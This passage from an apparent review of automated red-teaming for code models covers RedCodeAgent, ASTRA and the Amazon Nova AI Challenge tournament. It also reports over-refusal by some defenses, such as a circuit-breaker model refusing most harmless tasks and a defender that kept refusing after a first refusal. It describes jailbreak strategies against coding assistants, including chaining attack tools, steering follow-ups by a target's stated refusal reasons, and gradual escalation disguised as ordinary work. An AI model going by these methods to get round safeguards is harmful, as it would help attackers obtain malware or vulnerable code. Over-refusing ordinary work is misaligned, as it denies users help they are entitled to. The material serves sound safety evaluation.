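| OpenCodeInterpreter, RedCode-Gen | 9.4% | 35.6% | 59.1% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, RMCbench | 18.7% | 44.0% | 69.8% |
| ReAct agent, RedCode-Exec | 56.7% | 59.8% | 75.9% |
| ReAct agent, RedCode-Gen | 65.6% | 59.4% | 81.5% |
| ReAct agent, RMCbench | 66.5% | 65.9% | 71.4% |

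The gain was largest where the target usually refused. OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90% of the plain malware requests, and RedCodeAgent raised the success rate against it by about 50 percentage points. RedCodeAgent added only five points against the ReAct agent on RMCbench, where two thirds of the plain requests already succeeded. The RMCbench figures depend on a crude judge that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

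The single tools were again weak baselines. Guo and colleagues tested five tools, which did worse than the plain request in 21 of 30 comparisons. GCG had only 50 rounds of search in these tests, compared with 1,000 in RedCoder's experiment. An altered request can also lose its original purpose, and an agent that agrees to it may then do something harmless or produce code that doesn't run.

Many RedCode-Exec cases are also debatable failures. An agent that deletes a system file at its owner's request may only be doing its job, and more than half of the plain requests succeeded. Guo and colleagues assume that the user may be malicious and that nobody reviews the code before it runs. A developer who used these cases as training data would have to decide which ones the agent should refuse.

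### What the agent adds to its tools

RedCodeAgent tries the plain request first and can then use several tools, so the fairest baseline is a simple program that tries them all in a fixed order. Guo and colleagues estimated how well such a program would do against OpenCodeInterpreter on RedCode-Exec, and they also tested reduced versions of their agent.

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
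| Plain request | 55.5% |
| GCG | 54.7% |
| GCG with retries | 59.1% |
| Plain request, then GCG | 62.5% |
| RedCodeAgent with GCG as its only tool | 65.7% |
| Plain request, then the four general tools in turn | 68.6% |
| RedCodeAgent without memory | 61.2% |
| RedCodeAgent, full version | 72.5% |

RedCodeAgent outperforms the plain request by 17 points and the fixed sequence by about four. With GCG as its only tool, it outperforms the matching sequence by about three points. So most of the improvement comes from trying several different attacks, which does not require an agent.

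Memory matters more than the agent's ability to react to feedback. When Guo and colleagues ran the cases in random order, the success rate was 70.3% with memory and 61.2% without it. For the ReAct agent, the rates were 77.8% and 68.0%. Without memory, RedCodeAgent did worse against OpenCodeInterpreter than the fixed sequence, even though it could read the target's replies and adapt.

The success rate also depended on which model directed the attack. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced GPT-4o mini, the rate fell to 58.0%, barely above the rate for the plain request, because more than a third of its tool calls had formatting errors. With GPT-4o, the rate was 74.1%. Adding tools stopped helping after five, and with eight the rate was down to 69.0%.

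RedCodeAgent also succeeded in 82 cases against OpenCodeInterpreter where all the baselines failed, and in 78 against the ReAct agent. These are the most interesting cases for a developer, since no simpler method found them. But based on the totals, the fixed sequence found about 51 cases against OpenCodeInterpreter that RedCodeAgent missed, so the two methods are partly complementary. Some of the 82 cases may be due to extra tries, since retries alone raised GCG's rate by more than four points.

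### The cost of each case

RedCodeAgent took an average of 121 seconds per case on this test, compared with 36 for a plain request. The fixed sequence would have taken about 150 seconds if it had stopped at the first success. Microsoft's *RedCodeAgent*, a plain-language account of the same work, reports that a call to Advprompter, the slowest tool, took 96 seconds, while a call to AmpleGCG, the fastest of the general tools, took 9. RedCodeAgent saves time by using the slow tools mainly on hard cases, and 91.1% of its successes took four steps or fewer.

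RedCodeAgent is faster and slightly more successful than the fixed sequence, but it takes longer than plain requests. Dividing the time by the success rate gives about 65 seconds for each failure found with plain requests and 167 seconds for each one found with RedCodeAgent. The additional failures took about eight minutes each. A developer who only needs many examples could save time by writing more plain requests, while one who needs examples that plain requests miss might find the agent worth the extra time.

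### Other targets and defenses

Guo and colleagues also tested two commercial programming assistants, Cursor and Codeium. They used prompts that RedCodeAgent had already optimized in earlier tests, without having it adapt them to these products. The success rate on RedCode-Exec rose from 62.6% to 72.7% for Cursor and from 61.0% to 69.9% for Codeium. The results suggest that a fixed attack set written by an attacker agent can work better than the original requests, even on targets the agent has never interacted with. They provide little evidence of what the agent could do by interacting with the products directly.

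Two ready-made defenses had almost no effect on RedCodeAgent. Its success rate against OpenCodeInterpreter stayed at 72.5% with Meta's LlamaFirewall and fell only to 71.1% with Llama Guard 3. The defenses also hardly stopped plain requests, which succeeded 55.5% of the time without a defense and more than 53% of the time with either one. The filters seem to be poor at recognizing risky instructions to a coding agent, whether or not an attacker has disguised them, so these results don't prove that RedCodeAgent is good at disguising its attacks.

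### A later test of RedCodeAgent

RedCodeAgent did less well when other researchers used it as a baseline. In *RedEvoAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on three newer open-weight models running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used two sets of harmful tasks for AI agents, and most of the tasks have little to do with programming. In four of the six combinations of model and test set, at least one tool used alone did better than RedCodeAgent, and in two of them the plain request also did better.

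The largest gap was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentHarm, a test that grades how much of a harmful task the agent completes. RedCodeAgent scored 37.5%, the plain request 47.7% and a tool called FlipAttack 67.9%. FlipAttack was one of the worst tools in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where it never succeeded on RedCode-Gen. A tool's strength evidently depends on the target and the task, which is a good reason to use an attacker that can choose among tools. It also means a comparison can favor almost any method if the researcher picks weak tools as baselines.

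Zhang, Liu and colleagues were presenting a rival to RedCodeAgent, so they had reason to find fault with it. Their attacker measures each tool on separate practice cases before the test and keeps only the changes to its strategy that improve its results. In most of the Claude Code tests, it beat the best single tool by one to six points. A developer would not know in advance which tool was best, so even a small lead over the best one is useful. But this lead comes partly from practice on similar cases, and it is far smaller than the attacker's lead over an average tool.

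Neither RedCoder nor RedCodeAgent used the failures it found to train a safer code model. RedCoder used its conversations to train an attacker and a filter, and RedCodeAgent stored its successful attacks in its own memory. Guo and colleagues also restrict access to RedCodeAgent's memory and full set of successful prompts to prevent misuse. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for other researchers to find out whether these attacks would be better training data than a fixed set.

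## ASTRA and the search for a target's weak areas

ASTRA is an attacker agent designed to find failures and turn them into training data for safer code models. RedCoder and RedCodeAgent try to succeed on each task in a list they are given. ASTRA also chooses its tasks, and it tries to learn which areas of software development a particular target handles badly. Xu, Shen and colleagues, a Purdue University team called PurCL, built the system and described it in *ASTRA* (2025). PurCL won the attackers' side of that year's Amazon Nova AI Challenge, according to Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*.

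ASTRA tests its target on secure code generation, where the target fails if it writes vulnerable code, and on security guidance, where it fails if it reveals operational details of malicious activity. ASTRA first maps the possible requests, then uses a limited number of queries to probe the areas where the target looks weak, and turns the failures into training cases.

### Mapping the domain

Nobody can test every possible programming request, so ASTRA describes each one along several dimensions. For secure code generation, these include the type of weakness, the coding context (such as a web server), the programming language features involved and the type of task. Xu and colleagues picked by hand the dimensions they expected to cause failures, six for secure code generation and eight for security guidance.

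Each dimension is a hierarchy. For example, the weakness types in the CWE catalog fall into four broad groups: untrusted data reaching a sensitive operation, incorrect use of a library, numerical errors, and faults in the logic of a specific task. They are grouped because a model that mishandles one weakness probably mishandles related ones too.

A language model helps fill in the lowest levels. When asked to list the safety problems of an email assistant, a small model produced about 30 distinct ones. It produced about 260 when the system had it first name different aspects of the subject and then list problems within each.

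ASTRA then samples 3,000 requests from the map and tries them on a panel of large reasoning models, the team's own hardened models, which serve as stand-in targets, and the CodeGuru analyzer. Purdue University's *Purdue CS team earns recognition in Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes an in-house group that built the hardened models and another group that reproduced more than 17 known attack techniques. For each request, ASTRA records what share of the panel detects a violation. It draws most later samples from areas where that share is high, but keeps a fixed fraction random so the search doesn't settle too early.

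Xu and colleagues consider the most useful requests to be boundary cases, on which the panel disagrees. For instance, Claude 3.7 might label a program safe while CodeGuru flags it. Such cases are good for finding failures but riskier as training data, because the panel may disagree when one of its members is wrong as well as when the case is subtle.

### Spending a limited number of queries

ASTRA begins its attack on the actual target with these boundary cases. A small judge model checks each reply, and ASTRA uses the result to update its estimates for the request and the broader groups it belongs to. Xu and colleagues give the example of a routine request to free disk space. If the target's code deletes log files without any check, ASTRA raises its estimate for similar deletion tasks and tries those next. If the code protects the logs, ASTRA may drop the whole group and use its queries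 elsewhere.

The map keeps a count of successes and failures for each group. Xu and colleagues leave out the exact formulas for passing results between levels, but the basic estimate is simple:

estimated success rate = successes ÷ (successes + failures)

Suppose an attacker has succeeded in two of four attempts in one group and in 20 of 40 in another. The estimated success rate is 50% for both, but one more success would raise it to 60% for the smaller group and only about 51% for the larger. To choose a group, ASTRA draws a random value for each one from a probability distribution based on its successes and attempts, then takes the group with the highest draw. The draws vary more for groups with few attempts, so ASTRA sometimes chooses these groups even when their estimates are lower.

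This method saves queries only if similar requests tend to have similar results. It also makes each verdict matter more, because a single mistake by the judge can steer the search toward an area with no real weaknesses or away from an area with many.

Some evidence suggests that targets have distinct weak areas. Xu and colleagues attacked three defenses on secure code generation: a filter; a circuit breaker, a form of training that makes a model produce garbled output when a request resembles unsafe examples; and deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through written safety policies before it answers.

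| | Filter | Circuit breaker | Deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, completing code | 15% | 37% | 13% |
| Attack success, editing the user's code | 44% | 4% | 16% |
| Attack success, writing code from a description | 15% | 30% | 17% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 46% | 58% | 0% |

The circuit breaker would have ranked first in a test of only editing tasks and last in a test of only completion tasks. It appeared strong in editing because it refused most of those requests. The filter was also much weaker on complicated programs, where 41% of attacks succeeded, than on simple ones, where 14% did. Deliberative alignment had no comparable weak area, so a search by task type would have found little.

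### Turning failures into training cases

In the third stage, ASTRA adds a safe reply and a chain of reasoning to each successful attack. The developer then trains the target on these examples, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

To limit the loss of usefulness, Xu and colleagues propose training first on security examples alone. The developer then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to good answers on harmless tasks before and after this training. If the probability fell sharply on a task, the training probably damaged a useful skill, so the developer adds that task to the next round of training data. This could prevent the kind of damage that SafeCoder's training caused.

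### How much the search helps

Xu and colleagues compared ASTRA's search with a bandit algorithm, a standard method for dividing tries among options whose chances of success are unknown at the start. ASTRA found weaknesses faster in the first 100 to 300 conversations. With more conversations, both methods settled on the most vulnerable types of request, and their success rates converged.

The advantage therefore matters most when queries are scarce, as they were in the competition. A developer testing an in-house model can often run thousands of queries, and might do nearly as well with the simpler method. But if an expert or a slow analyzer has to judge each result, using fewer queries could still be worthwhile.

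This comparison was also a simulation. It used 30 types of request and took their chances of success from the average results for requests with the same attributes in earlier tournaments, instead of querying a model. The simulation was therefore built on the same assumption as ASTRA's search, that requests with similar attributes succeed at similar rates. That assumption may hold less well for a live target.

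The tournament results come from live targets but are harder to interpret. PurCL used a bandit with hand-made categories in the second tournament and the full ASTRA design in the third. In security guidance, success against one defender, labeled Blue-C, rose from 22% to over 90%. In secure code generation, ASTRA gained most against two of the strongest defenders, while success against Blue-C fell by about 20%. Xu and colleagues inspected the conversations and attributed this drop mainly to mistakes by ASTRA's judge. This is plausible because a judge that misses real flaws steers the search away from them.

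But the defenders may also have changed between tournaments. Sahai and colleagues explain that the defending teams received annotated data during the challenge so they could improve their models. Xu and colleagues had to match the anonymous defenders across tournaments by the wording of their refusals. They relied on their own model-based judge to measure the gains in security guidance, since human annotators struggled with obscure threats. The rise against Blue-C is too large to dismiss, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the new search from other changes.

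### The second component and the removal tests

When the target refuses, a second component of ASTRA uses the target's stated reasons to guide the rest of the conversation. In two practice rounds, it raised attack success by 6 to 39 percentage points, depending on the defender.

The gains were largest against defenders that disclosed their reasoning. The component added 39 points in one round and 18 in the other against Blue-D, and 23 and 26 against Blue-B. It added only 6 and 7 points against Blue-A, which kept refusing once it had refused. That policy also hurt users, because Blue-A rejected 51 of the 122 harmless requests that came after a refusal in the second practice round.

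This is more direct evidence for adapting to replies than RedCoder's comparison, because Xu and colleagues ran the same system with and without the component. But they did not compare the component with simply making the same number of extra attempts. RedCodeAgent's results suggest that retries alone can add a few points, but probably not 39.

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of ASTRA one at a time. For security guidance, they removed the second component and two kinds of link in the map. One kind connects a malicious activity to the smaller activities that make it up, and the other connects general categories to recent real-world cases.

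| Attack success rate | Phi-4-Mini | CodeLlama-7B | CodeGemma-7B | Circuit-breaker model | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASTRA | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Without the second component | 90.2% | 50.0% | 78.4% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Without links to component activities | 53.4% | 64.0% | 50.2% | 54.5% | 39.1% |
| Without links to recent cases | 48.0% | 49.6% | 46.1% | 45.4% | 37.6% |

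Removing either kind of link hurt performance more than removing the second component on most of the targets, with CodeLlama the main exception. Judging by the percentages in the first two rows, each target was probably tested on about 50 requests, perhaps fewer for the two protected ones, so small differences mean little. Much of ASTRA's strength seems to come from knowledge it has before the conversation starts, as with RedCodeAgent and its memory.

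In tests of secure code generation on four small models, Xu and colleagues removed one dimension of the map at a time. Removing the coding context lowered attack success by 9 to 24 percentage points, while removing the weakness type (CWE) or the language features lowered it by only 1 to 7. They suggest that a model may learn to avoid a flaw in one setting, such as a web server, but still overlook it in another, such as a command-line program. If so, a benchmark that varies only the weakness type will miss many failures. However, the full system succeeded 99% to 100% of the time on these models, so they are poor stand-ins for a well-defended target.

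### Results from the map alone

A later version of *ASTRA*, for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, adds results for nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Its abstract gives average attack success rates of 63.43% for security guidance and 70.46% for secure code generation. These two figures appear to be swapped, because the per-model results in PurCL's *About ASTRA* average 70.46% for guidance and 63.43% for code.

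These tests used requests sampled from the first stage, which ASTRA prepares without any contact with the target. The results therefore measure a fixed attack set, not the adaptive search. Even a fixed set can find many failures, as GPT-5 failed on 56.3% of the code requests and 68.7% of the guidance requests. These rates are weak evidence of how often the model fails in everyday use, because ASTRA chose the requests to cause failures.

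The breakdown by category is also a rough check on whether the map identifies weak areas. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded on 48.7% of requests prone to command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run system commands, and on 87.5% of requests prone to using discouraged programming interfaces. That difference is too large to be chance. The map of security guidance looks less informative. GPT-5's failure rate ranged from about 62% to 79% across 20 attack tactics. With only about 50 to 60 requests per tactic, chance alone could produce that spread. But attack tactic is just one of the dimensions, and others may predict failures better.

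### Realistic and contrived requests

ASTRA uses only realistic requests, meaning those that fall within a coding assistant's normal work. Many earlier attacks hide a request in an unrelated setting, such as fiction. Xu and colleagues argue that models are getting better at rejecting such out-of-place requests, and that failures on plausible ones matter more because legitimate users are more likely to encounter them. Realistic requests, by their definition, can still be uncommon, and one of their examples concerns tampering with a self-driving car's camera images.

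Xu and colleagues also say that the latest defenses, including their own, can "easily" stop the 17 earlier attacks they rebuilt, but their measurements are more mixed. Llama Guard blocked 76% of plain malicious requests. When they applied nine contrived attacks to such requests, it blocked between 43% and 95%, with a lower rate than for plain requests on five attacks and a higher rate on four. They attribute the higher rates to training on unrealistic templates, which would also explain why some templates backfired in Liu and colleagues' tests.

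The results against stronger defenses support their argument better. In security guidance, their circuit-breaker model stopped more than 80% of existing attacks on average, but ASTRA succeeded against a circuit-breaker model 90% of the time. The two tests used different requests, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a model can be trained to recognize contrived attacks and remain weak against plausible ones.

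A real adversary has no reason to keep requests realistic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could deliberately use contrived ones, and Guo and colleagues list the combined effects of different attack tools among the real-world risks that existing tests miss. Cisco's Talos group studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers easily bypass the models' guardrails. They could do this with contrived wording or with requests that look like ordinary work.

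Contrived attacks are nearly irrelevant when testing whether a model writes insecure code for well-meaning users, because those users have no reason to disguise their requests. When the test is whether the model will help with cyberattacks, the user is the adversary, and a developer who leaves out contrived attacks is assuming, without checking, that the model already handles them.

The Purdue researchers have since extended the case for realistic requests to coding agents. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a fixed set of 2,200 requests that would enable harm without stating harmful intent, and tested nine agents on it. Safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity. Checking each step an agent took caught considerably more harmful cases than relying on the agent to refuse the initial request, but still missed some. An agent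 may be unable to judge a plausible request from its wording alone, so training it to refuse more prompts may not be enough.

### The claim of more effective training

The original abstract claims that ASTRA's test cases "lead to 17% more effective alignment training". That figure does not appear in the results of any training experiment in the paper, and no experiment isolates the effect of failures found by the interactive attacker.

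The closest match is an experiment in which Xu and colleagues trained one model with deliberative alignment and another with the same method plus a more diverse set of coding tasks. The second model wrote secure code more often when tested on ASTRA's attack prompts. But the added tasks came from a procedure similar to ProSec's, not from ASTRA's interactive attacker. The improvement is evidence that more varied synthetic data helps, or perhaps just that more data does.

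For that test, Xu and colleagues selected coding tasks on which the untrained model had produced vulnerable code, so its baseline score was zero. The models trained with deliberative alignment wrote secure code on roughly 50% to 60% of these tasks. Some of that gain may come from the selection, because a model's replies vary and the untrained model would probably have passed a few of the tasks on a second try.

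Another experiment compared a circuit-breaker model with ProSec and with the original model, Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit breaker produced the highest share of secure code. Its training data included requests that induce vulnerable code, but it differed from ProSec in both its data and its training method, so it's unclear which one helped. Xu and colleagues found that the circuit breaker had learned to recognize risky-looking tasks instead of how to write secure code, which explains why it refused so many harmless tasks.

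The paper therefore lacks the controlled comparison of training data needed to support the 17% claim. The later abstract drops that claim and describes ASTRA as having two stages, mapping and exploration. It still claims that ASTRA finds 11% to 66% more problems than existing techniques, but the original paper doesn't directly test ASTRA against another published attacker on the same targets. ASTRA is better supported as a way to find failures than as a source of training data. *Adversarial Arena* (2026), a paper from Amazon, reports that data from competing attackers and defenders was effective for training public models, but that data came from many teams, so it doesn't show how much any one attacker contributed.

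## A tournament between attackers and defenders

The Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2025, which PurCL entered with ASTRA, let attackers and defenders improve against each other for several months. The laboratory tests of RedCoder and RedCodeAgent, by contrast, mostly used fixed targets. In the challenge, five university teams built attacker agents and five built safer coding assistants. After each tournament, the defenders received logs of their conversations, including the ones they had lost, and could train on them. By the third tournament, the defenders had become much harder for most attackers to beat, but it is difficult to tell how much of this came from training on the attacks.

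### The format

In earlier university competitions, Amazon let students' chatbots talk to users of its Alexa assistant. Sahai and colleagues, who ran the new challenge, wanted the same kind of live, varied data without exposing real people to unsafe replies, so they replaced the users with attacker agents. In each tournament, every attacker met every defender. Each of the 25 pairings held 200 conversations of up to five exchanges, for a total of 5,000 conversations.

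All the defenders started from the same code model with eight billion parameters, which Amazon built for the challenge and kept private. Attackers could have identified a public model and studied its inner workings. Amazon trained its model to be helpful and left the safety training to the teams. The model solved 78.0% of the HumanEval programming tasks, compared with 69.5% for Llama 3.1 at the same size and 88.4% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Sahai and colleagues report, without giving figures, that attacks developed on public models worked on Amazon's model at first, and that attacks developed against the teams' versions also worked on public models.

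A defending team could retrain the model, run several versions of it in sequence, and add rules and small filter models with up to 800 million parameters in total. Attackers could use any open-weight models. Neither side could call a commercial model during a conversation, and each had 45 seconds to answer. The contest was therefore between whole systems, and a defender could win a conversation because its filter caught an attack that would have succeeded against its model alone.

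Attacking teams complained that they learned too little about each defender in the first tournament. Starting with the second tournament, Amazon held an unscored probing round of 200 conversations per pairing before the scored round. Teams could not retrain or adjust their agents by hand between the two rounds, but the agents could adapt automatically. Amazon also shuffled the teams' labels each time so nobody knew which opponent they were facing.

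### Who wins a conversation

CodeGuru, the analyzer also used to evaluate RedCoder's attacks, first checked all the Python code in a conversation. If it found a flaw of at least medium severity, the attacker won. The remaining conversations went to three cybersecurity experts, who decided by majority vote whether the defender had helped with a cyberattack.

Amazon told the experts to concentrate on the attacker's intent so that they would not have to analyze every program. If a request was openly malicious, or would be malicious in most contexts, the attacker won if the defender supplied any Python code, even harmless code. The attacker also won if the defender explained in detail how to carry out an attack. These rules applied even if the defender added a warning or the attacker claimed that the request was for education or security testing. The defender was allowed to give general information,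 such as what ransomware is.

These rules made the labeling manageable, but they favor refusal. A defender that answered a malicious request with a safe substitute program would lose the conversation, and a developer who trained on that label would teach the model not to offer substitutes.

An attacker or defender also won if its opponent's system had a technical failure. This rule later had a surprisingly large effect on the standings.

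### How the scores work

An attacker's score for each pairing was its attack success rate, reduced if its successful attacks resembled one another:

adjusted attack success = attack success rate × diversity ÷ 100

The diversity score is based on BLEU, a measure of how many short sequences of words two texts share. Sahai and colleagues compared every pair of successful conversations in a pairing, and less overlap meant a higher score, up to 100. In the first tournament, one attacker succeeded in 59.5% of its conversations with one defender and had a diversity score of 96.68:

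59.5 × 96.68 ÷ 100 = 57.52

The attacker's overall score was the average of its results against the five defenders.

Amazon adjusted attackers' success rates for diversity to stop them from finding one successful attack and repeating it. The adjustment was small. Only three of the 74 diversity scores from the three tournaments were below 85, and all three belonged to the same attacker. Ranking the attackers by plain success rate would have changed the order only once, swapping fourth and fifth place in the second tournament. Either the attacks were diverse or BLEU, the metric used to score diversity, did not detect the repetition. BLEU compares wording, so it can score two paraphrases of the same attack as quite different. The scores also covered the defenders' replies, which vary even when the attack does not. Sahai and colleagues chose BLEU for its simplicity because they had no suitable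 data to test alternatives.

The adjustment for defenders was much harsher:

adjusted defense success = defense success rate × (utility ÷ 100)⁴

Utility is the defender's performance on harmless tasks as a percentage of the original model's. The tasks included programming problems and general questions about security. Amazon capped the score on each set of tasks at 100, so a team could not make up for a loss on one set by improving on another. One defender in the first tournament won 87.1% of its conversations but had a utility score of only 74.66:

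87.1 × 0.7466⁴ = 87.1 × 0.3107 = 27.06

The full results of that tournament show how much the fourth power mattered:

| Final rank | Defense success | Utility | Adjusted defense success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 100.0 | 90.10 |
| 2 | 75.1% | 91.91 | 53.58 |
| 3 | 50.3% | 100.0 | 50.30 |
| 4 | 87.1% | 74.66 | 27.06 |
| 5 | 41.4% | 82.55 | 19.22 |

The defender with the second-highest success rate finished fourth, behind one that lost almost half its conversations but was as useful as the original model. If Amazon had multiplied by utility only once, the fourth-place defender would have scored 65.0 and finished third. Sahai and colleagues tried several formulas and chose this one because it matched their sense that safety should not come at the expense of usefulness. No formula can determine how much usefulness a gain in safety is worth, but this one gave the teams a strong reason to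 avoid over-refusal. By the third tournament, the lowest utility score was 95.33.

### Whether the defenders became safer

Sahai and colleagues conclude that the defenders became "consistently safer with each tournament". The averages for the five defenders only partly support this:

| Average | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense success | 68.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
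| Utility | 89.8 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| Adjusted defense success | 48.1 | 59.9 | 69.4 |

The share of conversations that the defenders won fell slightly in the second tournament, by an amount that could be chance, and then rose by six percentage points in the third. Their adjusted score rose both times, by 21 points in total. About 17 of those points came from smaller penalties for lost utility, as the defenders became more useful each time, and about four came from winning more conversations.

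Even the utility scores are not strictly comparable, because Amazon changed the tests. It added realistic programming problems that involve servers and databases. After the second tournament, it also began disguising harmless problems with some of the attackers' simpler techniques. These changes were meant to catch over-refusal, so they probably made high scores harder to reach, and the gain in utility is likely to be real.

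The raw success rates, on the other hand, may understate the defenders' progress, because the attackers also received logs after each tournament and had the probing rounds from the second one on. A defender that wins 67% of its conversations against better-prepared attackers may well be safer than one that wins 69% against beginners. Sahai and colleagues read conversations from the second tournament and found that simple attacks that had worked in the first often failed. This is some evidence for their conclusion, though they did not count how often it happened.

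The averages also hide a striking split among the attackers:

| Average attack success | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked attacker | 44.2% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Other four attackers | 28.0% | 31.5% | 18.8% |

The published tables are anonymous, so the top-ranked attacker may have been a different team each time. In the third tournament, the four lower-ranked attackers did much worse than their counterparts had before, while the best one did better than any attacker in the earlier tournaments. That attacker accounted for 529 of the 1,039 conversations in which CodeGuru found vulnerable code.

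The defender that came second in that tournament is an extreme example. It lost 40 of its 800 conversations (5%) with the four weaker attackers, but 131 of its 200 (65.5%) with the strongest one. Without that attacker, the defender would have looked almost secure.

Sahai and colleagues explain the defenders' progress as growing resistance to attacks like those they had seen, and the split fits this explanation. Training on known attacks may have stopped most of the familiar ones but offered little protection against an attacker with better or newer methods. A developer who measures a high defense success rate against a few attacker agents therefore learns little about how well the defender will resist a new one.

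Two further comparisons would have made the conclusion much firmer. Amazon could have measured the defenders' progress against a fixed standard by keeping the defenders from the first tournament and running the third tournament's attackers against both the old and new versions. To find out whether the logs caused that progress, it would also have needed a control group of defenders that trained equally hard without them. Sahai and colleagues report neither comparison, although their tournament software had a mode for A/B tests, in which two versions of a system run side by side.

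### Vulnerable code and help with cyberattacks

The defenders' progress was also very uneven across the two kinds of failure:

| Conversations out of 5,000 | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
| Help with a cyberattack | 587 | 237 | 178 |

Between the first and third tournaments, the number of conversations in which defenders helped with a cyberattack fell by 70%, while the number in which they wrote vulnerable code rose by 7%. The two best defenders in the third tournament helped with an attack in only three and four of their 1,000 conversations, but wrote vulnerable code in 143 and 167.

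The order of the checks affects these counts. The experts saw only conversations in which CodeGuru had found nothing, so a conversation with both kinds of failure counted only as vulnerable code. The order cannot explain the drop, because among the conversations that CodeGuru had not flagged, the share that included help with a cyberattack fell from about 15% to less than 5%.

Sahai and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. First, code is a complex symbolic language, and a vulnerable program can differ so subtly from a secure one that a model has trouble reasoning about the distinction. Second, a model can't avoid writing vulnerable code by learning which requests to refuse.

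The second reason seems especially important. Refusal works for every malicious request, so a model that learns to recognize malice has solved most of the problem. Secure programming has no single response that works in every case, so a model that has learned to build database commands safely may still choose a weak encryption method.

But part of the drop may have come from attackers asking for help with cyberattacks less often. Sahai and colleagues note that teams on both sides focused more on vulnerable code as the challenge went on. In the third tournament, two attackers got help with a cyberattack in 10 and 7 of their 1,000 conversations, while another got it in 85. In the first tournament, the lowest number for any attacker was 40. The two attackers with the fewest successes in the third tournament may have mostly stopped trying. Without the number of attempts of each kind, it is impossible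 to say how much safer the defenders became against malicious requests.

The attackers who kept trying had more success when they opened with harmless requests and introduced the malicious purpose gradually. Three of the attacking teams started from Amazon's harmless test problems and altered them. Defenders had good reason to answer such problems, because refusing them lowered their utility score. Amazon responded with new tests in which a harmless request follows a malicious one, to check that a defender that had refused the first would help with the second.

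The count of vulnerable code mixes serious flaws with lesser ones. In the third tournament, CodeGuru's most frequent finding was resource leaks, with 1,221 cases, in which a program fails to release a resource, such as a file or connection, after using it. Command injection followed with 1,180 cases and insecure cryptography with 429. A leak may eventually slow or crash a program, but it is usually much less dangerous than command injection. Both counted equally if CodeGuru rated them medium severity or higher. Sahai and colleagues do not report how many conversations the attackers won through leaks alone, so a defender's score is only a rough guide to how dangerous its code would be.

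### What the defenders did with the logs

After every practice run and every tournament, Amazon gave the teams their conversation logs, CodeGuru's reports and their utility scores. The logs were of limited use as direct training data because a strong defender's logs contained few failures. The winner of the first tournament, for example, lost only 99 of its 1,000 conversations. All five defending teams instead had language models generate large amounts of synthetic training data.

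Sahai and colleagues describe two teams that built some of this data from the tournaments. Purpl3pwn3rs, from Carnegie Mellon University, used language models to write new examples that resembled past attacks. HokieTokie, from Virginia Tech, generated examples similar to its own model's failures and extracted general strategies and topics from the attackers' conversations. This approach can turn a few failures into many examples, but the new examples may be too similar to the original attacks. The other three teams relied more on public datasets, lists of known weaknesses and attacks they developed themselves.

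The teams also changed much more than their data. Most trained their models to reason about a request before answering it. Purpl3pwn3rs and LionCoders, from Columbia University, each trained an extra version of the model to repair vulnerable code before it reached the user. Others added filters for requests or replies. Because these changes were made together, the tournament scores do not show how much the logs helped apart from the other improvements.

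The results do support another of the organizers' conclusions, that making a model safer about vulnerable code need not make it less useful. The winner of the first tournament had the highest defense success rate and no measurable loss of utility. In the third tournament, the top four defenders all had utility scores of at least 98.9. These scores only compare each defender with one rather small model on Amazon's own tests, and a stronger model would have more ability to lose. Still, they are encouraging after the large losses of utility that SafeCoder's training caused.

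Keeping the utility tests relevant was hard. Each time the attackers changed their methods, the defenders could become overcautious about a new kind of harmless request that no test covered. Amazon wrote new tests and collected more from the attacking teams, but it could not keep up. Sahai and colleagues recommend that future competitions make attackers responsible for part of the utility testing.

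### Why the rankings swung

The teams' rankings changed considerably between tournaments. Sahai and colleagues believe the logs were the cause. The more often an attacker succeeded, the more of its attacks the defenders could train on before the next tournament. The defenders that had done worst also received the most examples of their own failures, so doing well in one tournament tended to make the next one harder for attackers and defenders alike.

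If this is right, the swings are indirect evidence that the logs made good training data. The explanation is plausible, but it can't be checked against the published tables because the anonymous labels change between tournaments. The tables suggest two other causes.

One is chance, which can easily move a score by a point or more with 1,000 conversations per defender. The top two defenders had adjusted scores of 79.2 and 78.1 in the second tournament and 82.1 and 81.3 in the third, so a repeat of either tournament might have reversed their order.

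The other is technical breakdowns. The third-ranked defender in the third tournament had 119, each counted as a loss. If Amazon had left those conversations out, its adjusted score would have been about 82.1 instead of 72.3, level with the winner's. The breakdowns also helped some attackers more than others. One attacker officially won 72 of its 200 conversations with this defender, but the experts and CodeGuru found an actual failure in only 13. Without the other 59, that attacker would have finished fourth instead of third, assuming its diversity scores stayed the same. A breakdown is a legitimate fault in a product, but it contains no unsafe reply to learn from, so a developer should remove breakdowns from the logs before training on them.

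The format also gave teams a reason to hold back, because an attacker that revealed its best method early would help the defenders prepare for it. Holding back could explain some of the strongest attacker's sudden success in the third tournament. Sahai and colleagues suggest holding tournaments more often, or keeping the systems online all the time, and ranking teams by a weighted average of many results. A team that held back would then lose points, and luck in any one tournament would matter less.

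### The final

Four attackers and four defenders reached the final. The first round of the final resembled the earlier tournaments. In the second, eight experts worked in pairs to attack the defenders by hand and test how useful the defenders were. The experts also reviewed a random sample of the automated attacks for qualities such as novelty. They then considered the first-round results and chose the winners together, so the final placings depended on their judgment as well as on the formulas.

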